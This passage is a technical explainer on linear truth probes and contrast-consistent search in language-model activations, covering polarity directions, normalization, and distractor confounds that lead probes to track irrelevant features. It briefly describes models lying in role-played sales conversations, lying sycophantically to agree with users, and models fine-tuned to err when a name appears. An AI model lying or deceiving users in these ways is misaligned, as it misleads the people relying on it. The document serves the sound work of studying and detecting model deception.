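A second set of experiments tested whether the models use the probe directions. Marks and Tegmark showed the model two Spanish translations labeled TRUE or FALSE, then a third for it to label. While the model processed the third, they added the probe's direction to the activations at the end of the statement, or subtracted it, and measured how much the answer changed. A value of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labeled false statements TRUE as confidently as it normally does true ones, or the reverse. None of the probe training sets below contains Spanish.

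| Training data | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
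| Likely and unlikely text | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In the 13-billion-parameter model, the mass-mean directions are far more effective than the logistic regression directions, although both kinds of probe classify the Spanish statements about equally well. This result is expected from the argument about non-orthogonal features. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the gap is much smaller, and logistic regression is slightly better at turning true into false.

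The comparison isn't quite fair to logistic regression, however, because some of the mass-mean probe's advantage may come from a longer push. Marks and Tegmark scaled each push to raise the probe's score for the average false statement to its score for the average true one. For a mass-mean probe that push is the whole vector $\mu^+ - \mu^-$, while for any other probe it is only the component of that vector along the probe's direction. If the probe's direction is 60 degrees away from the vector, the push is half as long.

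The last row of the table is harder to explain. A mass-mean direction learned from likely and unlikely text, with no true or false statements in it, had a larger causal effect on the 13-billion-parameter model than a logistic regression direction trained on truth. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the high correlation between truth and probability in the Spanish statements may account for this, but they list it among their open questions. So a strong causal effect on these statements is not enough to show that a direction encodes truth.

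### Negation

Marks and Tegmark plotted Llama-13B's representations of statements about cities and their negations. True and false statements separated within each dataset, but the two axes of separation were at right angles. For the "larger than" and "smaller than" datasets, the axes pointed in opposite directions. Marks and Tegmark had centered every dataset, so differences between the dataset means could not explain these results. They proposed that the model also represents some other feature, such as whether the city belongs to the country named. This feature correlates with truth in statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and with falsehood in negations like "The city of Paris is not in France".

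Bürger and colleagues turned this idea into a model that can be fitted. They call a statement's being affirmative or negated its polarity. With $y_{ij}$ as the truth label, as before, and $q_i$ as +1 for an affirmative dataset and −1 for a negated one, they approximate each activation by

$$\hat{x}_{ij} = \mu_i + y_{ij}\,t_G + y_{ij}\,q_i\,t_P.$$

The general truth direction $t_G$ points from false to true in every dataset. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

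To fit the model, they estimate $\mu_i$ by the average activation of dataset $i$, which equals the offset only if the dataset is balanced. They subtract it and find the $t_G$ and $t_P$ that minimize the squared error, with equally many statements from each dataset. When the data are balanced, the solution is simple. Let $h_A$ be half the difference between the true and false averages of the affirmative statements, and $h_N$ the same for the negated ones. The model makes $h_A = t_G + t_P$ and $h_N = t_G - t_P$, so

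$$t_G = \tfrac{1}{2}(h_A + h_N), \qquad t_P = \tfrac{1}{2}(h_A - h_N).$$

In balanced data, $t_G$ is half the mass-mean direction of the pooled statements. Pooling statements with their negations works because $t_P$ cancels in the average.

Bürger and colleagues trained on five of six topics and tested on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. In Llama-3-8B, the AUROC along $t_G$ was close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. Along $t_P$ it was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones, as their two-direction model predicts. Logistic regression on centered activations, without a bias term, separated true from false statements about as well as $t_G$ did. Bürger and colleagues found a similar pair of directions in models from the Gemma, Mistral and Llama-2 families.

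### Why subtracting a mean leaves polarity in place

Four statements illustrate the problem, in coordinates along $t_G$ and $t_P$ after centering.

| Statement | Truth | Polarity | (General, polarity-sensitive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | affirmative | (+1, +1) |
| Paris is in Japan | false | affirmative | (−1, −1) |
| Paris is not in Japan | true | negated | (+1, −1) |
| Paris is not in France | false | negated | (−1, +1) |

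Negation can affect activations in two ways. It can shift all negated statements by the same amount, which centering removes. It also reverses the second coordinate, but this reversal averages to zero within each dataset, so centering doesn't remove it. The second coordinate is +1 whenever the city and country match. Centering would remove it only if statements of both polarities were grouped by whether the city and country match, and anyone who can group them that way already knows which statements are true.

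The model also predicts how a probe trained only on affirmative statements will do on negated ones. Its direction is proportional to $t_G + t_P$, and true and false negated statements differ by $2(t_G - t_P)$. The average true statement therefore outscores the average false one by an amount proportional to

$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = |t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2.$$

If $t_G$ is longer than $t_P$, the probe ranks negated statements better than chance. If they are equally long, as in the table, the two truth axes are at right angles and the probe ranks negated statements at chance. If $t_P$ is longer, the probe ranks most pairs backwards.

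This fits what Marks and Tegmark saw across the layers of Llama-2-13B. The truth axes of the city statements and their negations point in opposite directions in early layers, then become perpendicular, and align in later layers. In the terms of the model, the match between city and country dominates in early layers, and truth dominates in later ones.

### The threshold again

Bürger and colleagues built a classifier, TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction), that doesn't require centering each new dataset. It projects an activation onto $t_G$ and onto a second direction that separates affirmative from negated statements, then fits a logistic regression to the two projections. Including the second projection allows the threshold along $t_G$ to differ between affirmative and negated statements. On unseen topics, TTPD averaged 93.9 percent accuracy, compared with 94.6 percent for logistic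 regression and 92.2 percent for a mass-mean probe with a learned bias term.

Many of the remaining errors were threshold errors. TTPD misclassified about 200 false city statements and no true ones, although the AUROC along $t_G$ for the same dataset was 1.0. The direction therefore separated true from false city statements perfectly, but the threshold learned from the other topics was in the wrong place. Subtracting the mean of the city dataset would probably have corrected most of these errors, since half of the city statements are true.

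They also tested the classifiers on role-played conversations in which Llama-3-8B sometimes lied, for instance as an estate agent hiding a termite problem. TTPD classified 93.8 percent of the clear replies correctly, the mass-mean probe 90.5 percent and logistic regression 79 percent. True and false replies separated almost perfectly along $t_G$, but with an AUROC of only about 0.86 along the logistic regression direction. Bürger and colleagues suspect that logistic regression does worse because it learns the direction and threshold together. With 104 clear replies, it is uncertain whether TTPD is better than the mass-mean probe, but logistic regression's lower accuracy is unlikely to be due to chance.

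### How far truth directions transfer

Later studies have tested more models and more kinds of truth, mostly with AUROC. A shared offset doesn't change AUROC, so the failures they report with it come from the probe's direction or from differences within the test set.

How well a probe works on negated statements depends heavily on the model. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements from the same six topics and tested them on the negations. With Llama-2-7B, the probes did no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.5) on any topic. They beat chance on four topics with Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five with Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six with the instruction-tuned version of that model. Beating chance means roughly that $t_G$ has become more important than $t_P$, and a probe can do so while still making many mistakes. The choice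 of probe made little difference in the stronger models, which supports Bao and colleagues' view that the inconsistency lies in the weaker models and not in the probing method.

Running the probes on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights checks that probing doesn't create a truth direction by itself. On this copy, the AUROC on statements about animals was between 0.50 and 0.58 for four kinds of probe, with the mass-mean probe highest. On the trained model, it was 1.0 for all four.

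Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* that the direction separating correct from incorrect answers in one task is nearly orthogonal to the corresponding direction in another. If so, the additive model has no single $t$ that works across tasks, even after centering.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, object to measuring this with ordinary cosine similarity. Activations vary mostly along a small number of directions, so two probes can differ in thousands of weights that hardly affect any score. They weight the comparison by the covariance of the test data:

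$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

Across pairs of datasets, this number accounted for 98 percent of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56 percent for the ordinary cosine. This is partly expected, because the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe was trained on the test domain and works well there, another probe whose scores correlate with its scores will also rank the statements well. Still, the result means a small ordinary cosine is poor evidence that two tasks have separate truth directions.

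In the same study, Ying and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five types of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes for any one type transferred well to the others, but they failed almost entirely (AUROC about 0.55) on two kinds of lying. In one, the model gives up its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In the other, the model is prompted to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement goes against what the user expects and counts as a lie.

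A probe trained on the second kind scored about 0.28 on the five ordinary types, well below chance. The labels explain at least part of this. Under the instruction to be dishonest, true statements are labeled "lie", so the label combines literal truth with the instruction, much as $t_P$ combines truth with polarity. A probe that learned only literal truth from this dataset would rank ordinary statements exactly backwards and score 0, so 0.28 suggests that the probe learned a mixture. Transfer in the other direction fits this account less well, because a probe that detects literal truth should also have scored far below 0.5 on the inverted dataset.

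A probe trained on all domains together performed well on each of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that general and domain-specific truth directions coexist, and that training on a single domain finds a blend of the two. They also note that joint training could produce a general direction by adding up several specific ones. Their steering experiments on Llama-8B give some support to this explanation. Most of the domain-specific directions made the model favor correct answers to factual questions slightly more, while the general direction made it favor them slightly less.

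## Normalization in contrast-consistent search

The probes of Marks and Tegmark and of Bürger and colleagues learned from statements labeled true or false. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) relies instead on the fact that "Yes" and "No" can't both be the right answer to the same question. It looks for a direction along which the two answers get opposite scores. A truth direction fits this description, but so does the direction separating the word "Yes" from the word "No", and the difference between the words is often larger than the difference in truth. Without centering, CCS could learn to recognize the answer word, so centering matters more here than for a supervised probe.

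### From a question to an answer

The two answers in a contrast pair can be words other than "yes" and "no". In one example from Burns and colleagues, a text quotes the film review "I loved this movie.", asks whether its sentiment is positive or negative, and ends with "positive" in one version and "negative" in the other. Other datasets use "choice 1" and "choice 2". Here, the "Yes" completion means the version of question $q_i$ with the first answer, $x_i^+$, and the "No" completion means the version with the second, $x_i^-$, whatever the words are.

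The language model processes the two completions separately. In the main experiments, Burns and colleagues kept the last layer's activation at the last token, written $\phi(x_i^+)$ and $\phi(x_i^-)$. They then centered the two kinds of completion separately:

$$\tilde\phi(x_i^+) = \phi(x_i^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x_i^-) = \phi(x_i^-) - \mu^-.$$

Here $\mu^+$ is the average activation of all "Yes" completions and $\mu^-$ that of all "No" completions. This step is per-answer normalization. The probe turns a normalized activation into a probability that the completion is true,

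$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta \cdot \tilde\phi(x) + b),$$

and training looks for the direction $\theta$ and bias $b$ that minimize the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[\,p(x_i^+) - \left(1 - p(x_i^-)\right)\right]^2,$$

$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\left\{p(x_i^+),\; p(x_i^-)\right\}^2.$$

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving every completion a probability of one half, so the confidence loss penalizes pairs in which neither probability is close to zero. The confidence loss isn't enough on its own, because it is zero for a probe that gives both completions a probability of zero.

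Training starts from a random direction and can end in different places. Burns and colleagues therefore ran it ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss, a choice that needs no labels. To answer a question, they averaged the probability that "Yes" is true and the probability that "No" is false,

$$\tilde p(q_i) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,p(x_i^+) + \left(1 - p(x_i^-)\right)\right],$$

and compared the result with one half.

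### What the probe would learn without normalization

Suppose an activation has three coordinates: truth, the answer word, and the subject of the question. The two questions below also come from the paper, but the numbers are invented. The correct answer is yes for one question and no for the other, so the truth coordinate averages to zero in both $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$.

| Completion | Before | Mean | After |
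|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes (true) | (+1, +5, +3) | (0, +5, 0) | (+1, 0, +3) |
| Are cats mammals? No (false) | (−1, −5, +3) | (0, −5, 0) | (−1, 0, +3) |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? Yes (false) | (−1, +5, −3) | (0, +5, 0) | (−1, 0, −3) |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? No (true) | (+1, −5, −3) | (0, −5, 0) | (+1, 0, −3) |

Before normalization, a probe with a weight of 1 on the answer word and no bias gives both "Yes" completions a probability of 0.993 and both "No" completions 0.007. Each question's two probabilities add up to 1, so the consistency loss is zero, and the confidence loss is about 0.00004, even though this probe answers yes to every question. A probe with the same weight on truth instead gives probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27 and a loss of 0.07. A larger weight brings either probe's loss as close to zero as one likes, so minimizing the loss doesn't select truth over the answer word,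 and the answer word reaches a low loss with smaller weights.

After normalization, the answer-word coordinate is zero everywhere, so a probe that uses only this coordinate gives every completion the same probability. With no bias, that probability is one half and the loss is 0.25. The best bias gives a probability of 0.4 and a loss of 0.20. The truth coordinate hasn't changed, and its loss of 0.07 is now lower than the lowest loss possible with the answer-word coordinate.

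The subject coordinate is still present, but the consistency loss keeps the probe from using it. A weight of 1 on the subject gives both cat completions a probability of 0.95 and both arithmetic completions 0.05. The pairs sum to 1.9 and 0.1 instead of 1, and the average loss is 1.27.

The averaging step removes whatever the two completions share, even if the probe's direction is not perfect. The average $\tilde p(q_i)$ exceeds one half exactly when $p(x_i^+)$ exceeds $p(x_i^-)$. As Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, point out, the answer therefore depends only on the sign of $\theta \cdot (\tilde\phi(x_i^+) - \tilde\phi(x_i^-))$, and the bias cancels. In terms of the original activations, CCS answers yes when

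$$\theta \cdot \left(\phi(x_i^+) - \phi(x_i^-)\right) > \theta \cdot (\mu^+ - \mu^-).$$

The left side is how far the activation moves along $\theta$ when the answer changes from "No" to "Yes". The right side is the average of this movement over the dataset. So normalization also sets the threshold, as centering on the test set did for the truth probes in the previous section. CCS answers "Yes" to questions where the movement is above average, which will usually be about half of them.

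Because only the difference within a pair counts, CCS can answer questions correctly even when no single threshold separates true completions from false ones. For the same reason, its outputs are not reliable as probabilities. Fry and colleagues tested CCS on BoolQ, a set of yes-no questions, with UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with an encoder for the input and a decoder for the output. The probabilities from the encoder's activations looked much more confident than those from the decoder's, but CCS was 52 percent accurate on the encoder and 98 percent accurate on the decoder.

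### Separate means for each template

Burns and colleagues phrased each dataset's questions using about nine different templates. They trained one probe on all the templates together but normalized each template separately, so a dataset with nine templates has eighteen means, one for each answer under each template. The normalization therefore controls for the template as well as the answer.

Normalizing each template separately removes more than the template's overall offset, which cancels within each pair anyway. Suppose the answer-word coordinate is +7 for "Yes" and −7 for "No" in template A, but only +3 and −3 in template B. With equally many questions in each template, the pooled means are +5 and −5. Subtracting them leaves +2 for "Yes" and −2 for "No" in template A, and −2 for "Yes" and +2 for "No" in template B. The two members of every pair still have opposite scores, so a probe can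 satisfy both the consistency and confidence losses by answering yes to everything in template A and no to everything in template B. Subtracting separate "Yes" and "No" means for each template reduces all four numbers to zero. Distractors inside a single template can survive in the same way, since the experimenter has no separate means to subtract for them.

Per-answer normalization also depends on the "Yes" completions having something in common. In PIQA, a test of physical common sense, the possible answers are whole sentences that differ between questions. Subtracting the average over all first answers removes very little of the difference between two particular sentences, so the probe can still use any feature that distinguishes them, such as length.

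In an appendix on normalization, Burns and colleagues say they also rescaled the activations, dividing each of the two groups by its average norm times $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates. They call this "less essential" than subtracting the mean and say many other scalings would probably work, but they don't report accuracies with either step left out. Later descriptions of the method, including that of Fry and colleagues, use the standard deviation instead. If the "Yes" and "No" groups have different scales, dividing each by its own leaves part of the subject coordinate in the pair difference, where it would otherwise cancel.

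Researchers still use the centering step. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) applied it to Llama 3.1 models in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, reasoning that without it, most of the difference within a pair probably comes from the appended answer token.

### The top principal component

Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler method that needs neither loss. It computes the normalized difference $\tilde\phi(x_i^+) - \tilde\phi(x_i^-)$ for every pair, finds the first principal component of these differences, and classifies each pair by the sign of its projection onto that component. In the table above, the differences are (+2, 0, 0) for the cat question and (−2, 0, 0) for the arithmetic question, so the first component is the truth direction. In the main experiments, this method averaged 70.1 percent accuracy, compared with 71.2 percent for CCS.

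The two methods are more closely related than they look. For a direction $w$, let $X = w \cdot \tilde\phi(x^+)$ and $Y = w \cdot \tilde\phi(x^-)$ be the scores of the two completions. Normalization makes both average to zero, so the variance of their difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(X - Y) = E[X^2] + E[Y^2] - 2E[XY].$$

*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) matches these terms to the two losses. The squares are large when the scores are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The term $-2E[XY]$ is large when the two scores have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. In the table, the terms sum to $1 + 1 + 2 = 4$ for truth and $9 + 9 - 18 = 0$ for the subject.

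PCA already subtracts the average difference, $\mu^+ - \mu^-$, so centering beforehand doesn't change the principal component when the data come from a single template. Centering does change it when the data come from several templates, because each template has its own average difference.

The variance of the difference can also be large when the scores in the two completions are uncorrelated. If a feature takes the values +2 and −2 at random, independently in the two completions, the variance of its difference is $4 + 4 - 0 = 8$, twice that of truth in the example. PCA would choose this feature. The consistency loss would penalize it, because the two scores have the same sign in half of the pairs.

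In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) found what looks like this failure in Llama-2-7B. They compared the methods on nine datasets, using the activation either at the answer word or at the period after it. At the answer word, the principal component usually did about as well as CCS. At the period, it fell to near chance on three datasets where CCS still worked. They also tested a method that drops the squares and maximizes only $-2E[XY]$.

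| Dataset, activation at the period | CCS, median accuracy | Top principal component | Only $-2E[XY]$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| City statements | 98% | 51% | 99% |
| Number comparisons | 92% | 56% | 93% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 53% | 93% |

The last column supports the explanation that PCA had chosen a direction with large variance and little consistency. The truth signal was still present in the second principal component, which classified 97 percent of the city statements correctly.

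The confidence loss also favors directions with large variance, and CCS seems to need that preference. When Schouten and Bloem trained on the consistency loss alone, accuracy on five datasets fell to between 60 and 70 percent. With only the confidence loss, it was 81 to 100 percent. The consistency loss is low along any direction in which activations barely vary, because both probabilities are then close to one half. Normalization creates such a direction by removing the average difference between the answer words. Their version of CCS differs slightly from the original in that it uses a symmetric confidence loss and no bias. The missing bias probably explains why the confidence loss worked alone. Scores of centered activations average to zero, so a probe without a bias can't classify every completion as false.

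The research group EleutherAI obtained a contrasting result on consistency. It weighted the variance and consistency terms separately and tested the probes on models fine-tuned to make systematic errors when the prompt contains the name Bob, but to answer truthfully when it contains Alice. It trained the probes on Alice's easier questions and tested how well they ranked answers to Bob's harder ones. Averaged over all layers, the consistency term hurt performance and the variance term improved it. The best settings reached an AUROC of 0.648, while equal weights, which amount to the principal-component method, reached 0.611. These differences are small, and transfer to contexts with wrong outputs is a different test from accuracy within a dataset. Still, the two studies together give little reason to think that one fixed balance between the terms is right for every task.

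### Results on ten datasets

Burns and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets, which cover sentiment, news topics, story endings, common sense and other kinds of question. They drew 1,000 examples from each dataset, or all 500 from the smallest, with equal numbers of each label. They trained on 60 percent of these examples and tested on the rest.

Burns and colleagues' main baseline is the model's zero-shot answer, given without worked examples in the prompt. Models are often biased towards one answer, so they calibrated this baseline by moving its threshold until half of the predictions were yes. Calibration alone raised average accuracy from 62.8 to 67.2 percent. For a ceiling, they used logistic regression trained with labels on the same normalized activations.

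| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Top principal component | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 65.7% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 77.0% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 60.8% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 68.3% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 78.8% | 89.8% |
| T0 | 90.5% | 77.6% | 65.3% | 90.5% |
| Average without T0 | 67.2% | 71.2% | 70.1% | 83.7% |

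The averages leave out T0 because its training had included nine of the ten datasets. Accuracy also varied less between templates with CCS than with calibrated zero-shot. The standard deviation across templates averaged 3.2 percentage points for CCS, 6.1 for calibrated zero-shot and 2.4 for logistic regression.

CCS beats the zero-shot baseline by four points on average, but over 90 percent of that gain comes from T5 and GPT-J, the two models with the lowest zero-shot accuracy. Logistic regression beats CCS by 12.5 points, so the activations contain a good deal of usable information that CCS doesn't find. The comparison with zero-shot is fair in one important respect, because both methods benefit from the balanced labels. Calibration makes half of the zero-shot predictions yes, and per-answer normalization has a similar effect on CCS.

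In another experiment, Burns and colleagues put absurd answers before each question, for example that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. This lowered UnifiedQA's calibrated zero-shot accuracy from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while CCS went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. They had hoped to show that CCS finds what a model knows even when its output is false. But a prefix of correct answers had a similar effect, so the absurd prefix may have confused the model without making it imitate falsehoods. CCS reached 83.8 percent with activations from the encoder, but with activations from the decoder it fell from 81.0 to 73.5 percent. Normalization may account for some of the robustness, since it removes any shift that a fixed prefix causes in all completions.

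CCS also transferred well between datasets. Probes trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8 percent accuracy on the other datasets, about the same as probes trained and tested on the same dataset. Burns and colleagues normalized every dataset with its own means in these tests, so the results are evidence that the direction transfers, but they don't show how well a probe would classify a single question from an unfamiliar source.

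### Where the labels come in

CCS trains without labels, but these experiments used labels before and after training. Before training, they used labels to balance the datasets so that each answer was right for half of the questions. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that every training set in the original study was balanced this way, so the method's performance may depend on that balance. If one answer were right more often than the other, normalization would subtract part of the truth signal.

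Burns and colleagues also used labels to decide which side of the probe means yes. Reversing the signs of $\theta$ and $b$ turns every probability $p$ into $1 - p$, and a consistent probe has the same loss either way. They computed the accuracy of both assignments on each test set and reported the higher one. With 400 test questions, this choice adds only about two percentage points to the accuracy of a probe that guesses at random. But it also keeps accuracy from falling below 50 percent, so a probe that gets 30 percent of a dataset right counts as 70 percent accurate. If the same rule applied in the transfer tests, as the paper implies, those tests can't detect a direction that reverses from one dataset to another. The previous section described such reversals between affirmative and negated statements.

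The rule also raises the accuracy that an uninformed probe can reach. Fry and colleagues compared probes on five datasets and four sets of activations. Random directions averaged 64 percent, CCS 71 percent, the top principal component 73 percent and supervised probes 87 percent. Random directions would average 50 percent if their signs were random too, so the 64 percent must depend on choosing the better sign. The 64 percent also suggests that truth accounts for much of what is left in the normalized differences, since most directions would then pick up some of it. Fry and colleagues conclude that the contrast pairs matter more for the success of CCS than the exact loss function. All the probes used both contrast pairs and normalization, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two.

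Burns and colleagues describe a way to choose the sign without labels. If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, one must be true and the other false. Joining them with "and" gives a false statement, so the side it falls on is the false side. They present this as possible in principle and did not use it in their evaluations. The method requires a model that represents the truth of compound statements and a probe that still works on them. Using a few questions with known answers would be simpler. EleutherAI used labeled examples to choose the sign of its probes.

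## Confounds that survive normalization, and centering within clusters

Per-answer normalization removes the average difference between "Yes" and "No" completions, so CCS can find truth if truth is the strongest feature that still distinguishes them. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues argued that the CCS loss gives no reason to expect this. They proved that a probe for any yes-or-no property of a question can reach the lowest possible loss. They also built datasets in which CCS learned to recognize an irrelevant word or a fictional character's opinion, even after normalization.

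### Any property of a question can reach zero loss

Let $h$ assign 0 or 1 to every question by any rule, for instance 1 if the question has an even number of letters. Give the "Yes" completion of question $q_i$ the probability $h(q_i)$ and the "No" completion the probability $1 - h(q_i)$. The two probabilities always add up to 1, so the consistency loss is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence loss is zero too. The averaged prediction is

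$$\tilde p(q_i) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[h(q_i) + 1 - (1 - h(q_i))\right] = h(q_i),$$

so this probe answers every question by counting letters and still has the best possible loss. A real probe's sigmoid never quite reaches 0 or 1, but it can come as close as one likes.

A second theorem starts from an existing probe. Suppose the probe gives the two completions of a question probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, and so answers yes. Replacing each probability $p$ with $1 - p$ gives 0.1 and 0.8, which changes the answer to no, but the consistency loss is 0.01 in both cases. Doing this for selected questions can produce any set of answers without changing the loss. The loss stays exactly the same only if the confidence loss treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike, so Farquhar and colleagues used a symmetric confidence loss in the proof and in their experiments.

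They point out that the theorems show only that such probes exist. A linear probe may be unable to express them, and training may not find them. But with only 600 training pairs and 4,096 numbers in each activation, a linear probe can usually divide the training questions in any way. It will apply the same rule to new questions only if the model's activations contain something that corresponds to the rule. Which of the represented features CCS finds is an empirical question.

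### Distractor words and a fictional expert

Farquhar and colleagues worked mainly with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, and repeated the experiments on T5-11B and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions. They trained each probe from 50 random starting points and reported all 50 results, whereas Burns and colleagues had kept the run with the lowest loss. Besides CCS, Farquhar and colleagues tested the top principal component and k-means, which sorts the pair differences into two clusters.

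Farquhar and colleagues put each film review in two prompts, one calling its sentiment "positive" and the other "negative". They added the word "Banana" to both prompts for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" to both for the other half. On Chinchilla, all three methods classified sentiment well without the extra word, but their accuracy fell to chance (50 percent) with it. The principal component and k-means sorted the reviews by "Banana" and "Shed" instead. The CCS results depended on the starting point, and a substantial number of the 50 probes separated the two words with 100 percent accuracy.

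On DBpedia, a topic classification dataset, the correct answer was more prominent than the distractor word in Chinchilla's activations, and the principal component and k-means still found it. T5-FLAN-XXL was also less affected by the distractor, although some of its CCS probes learned it too.

Few real datasets contain texts that end in "Banana", so another experiment used a more natural distractor. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews and said she thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. On Chinchilla, all three methods predicted Alice's opinion and failed to predict the sentiment of the review. T5-FLAN-XXL showed a comparable effect only when the prompt stated her opinion five times. The probes may not have detected an opinion. Farquhar and colleagues note that a feature that tracks whether Alice's word is the same as the final answer would give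 identical results.

They also changed the wording of the prompt without adding a distractor, using questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. One prompt asked directly whether an answer was true. Another added instructions to interpret the question literally and avoid common myths, and a third said that a Professor Smith had been given these instructions. On Chinchilla, the direct prompt gave the lowest accuracy, particularly for the principal component and k-means. On T5-11B, most accuracies were close to chance whatever the wording.

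### Why a shared word does not cancel

The result with the distractor words is puzzling. Both members of a pair end in "Banana", so the word should cancel in their difference, and the consistency loss should penalize a probe that relies on it, just as with the question's subject in the cats and arithmetic example.

Laurito and colleagues explain it by assuming that the model represents combinations of features as well as the features themselves. An interaction feature depends on a combination of two others, here the answer word and the distractor. In the invented activations below, the interaction coordinate is +1 for "positive" with "Banana" and for "negative" with "Shed", and −1 for the other two combinations.

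| Completion ends in | (Answer word, distractor, interaction) | After per-answer normalization |
|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | (+1, +1, +1) | (0, +1, +1) |
| negative. Banana | (−1, +1, −1) | (0, +1, −1) |
| positive. Shed | (+1, −1, −1) | (0, −1, −1) |
| negative. Shed | (−1, −1, +1) | (0, −1, +1) |

Normalization sets the answer-word coordinate to zero, and the distractor coordinate cancels within each pair. But the interaction coordinate averages to zero over the "positive" completions and over the "negative" ones, so subtracting these averages leaves it unchanged. The difference within a pair is therefore (0, 0, +2) for "Banana" pairs and (0, 0, −2) for "Shed" pairs. A probe on the interaction coordinate gives the two completions of each review opposite scores, as both CCS losses require, and its final answer is "yes" for "Banana" and "no" for "Shed". This is the probe from the first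 theorem, with the distractor word as $h$.

The same calculation works for interactions of any size. Let $a$ be the difference that the answer word makes by itself, and let $\Delta_j$ be the additional difference it makes when distractor word $j$ is present. With $y_i = +1$ if the first answer is right for question $i$ and −1 if the second is, and $t$ for the truth direction, the difference within a pair is

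$$\phi(x_i^+) - \phi(x_i^-) = a + \Delta_j + 2y_i\,t.$$

Each distractor word appears in half of the pairs. If each answer is also right half of the time, the truth term averages to zero and the mean difference is $a + \tfrac{1}{2}(\Delta_1 + \Delta_2)$. Subtracting this mean from a pair with the first word leaves

$$\Delta_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(\Delta_1 + \Delta_2) + 2y_i\,t = +\tfrac{1}{2}(\Delta_1 - \Delta_2) + 2y_i\,t,$$

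and from a pair with the second word

$$\Delta_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(\Delta_1 + \Delta_2) + 2y_i\,t = -\tfrac{1}{2}(\Delta_1 - \Delta_2) + 2y_i\,t.$$

The term for the answer word alone is gone, but half the difference between the two interaction terms remains, with opposite signs for the two distractor words. If the distractor words affected the answer in the same way, $\Delta_1$ would equal $\Delta_2$ and nothing would remain. The pooled templates in the previous section left the same kind of remainder.

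If the truth and distractor directions are at right angles, these expressions give the pair differences a variance of $4|t|^2$ along the truth direction and $\tfrac{1}{4}|\Delta_1 - \Delta_2|^2$ along the distractor direction. The top principal component therefore follows the distractor when $|\Delta_1 - \Delta_2|$ is more than four times $|t|$. The distractor's variance is largest when the two words are evenly split. If only one pair in twenty contained "Banana", the interaction would have to be about 2.3 times as strong to have the same variance.

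In this task, the truth of a completion is an interaction between the answer word and the sentiment of the review, because the completion "positive" is true exactly when the review is positive. Removing every interaction with the answer word would therefore remove truth as well.

### Evidence for interaction features

A language model may not represent something as useless as the combination of "positive" and "Banana". Marks, who co-wrote *The Geometry of Truth*, doubted that it would and tested a similar case in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024). The XOR (exclusive or) of two features is present when exactly one of them is. Marks put "Alice:" in front of half of the city statements and their negations and "Bob:" in front of the rest, and took activations from Llama-2-13B.

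Marks then centered the affirmative and negated statements separately. A linear probe could no longer detect whether a statement contained "not", but it could still detect whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present. Probes on activations that had not been centered this way could also detect combinations of "true" or "false" with "banana" or "shed". In a control with the model's weights shuffled, a probe for exactly one of "Alice" and "not" reached at most 75 percent accuracy, which a linear probe can achieve by detecting only whether at least one of the two is present.

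Interaction features are harder to find in some settings than in others. A reader of the post who combined the name with the sentiment of Amazon reviews, using a different model, got no more than 75 percent. Another reader suggested that models may not compute these combinations for any purpose. The presence of one feature may slightly change how the model computes the other, and a probe can detect the change if it is systematic.

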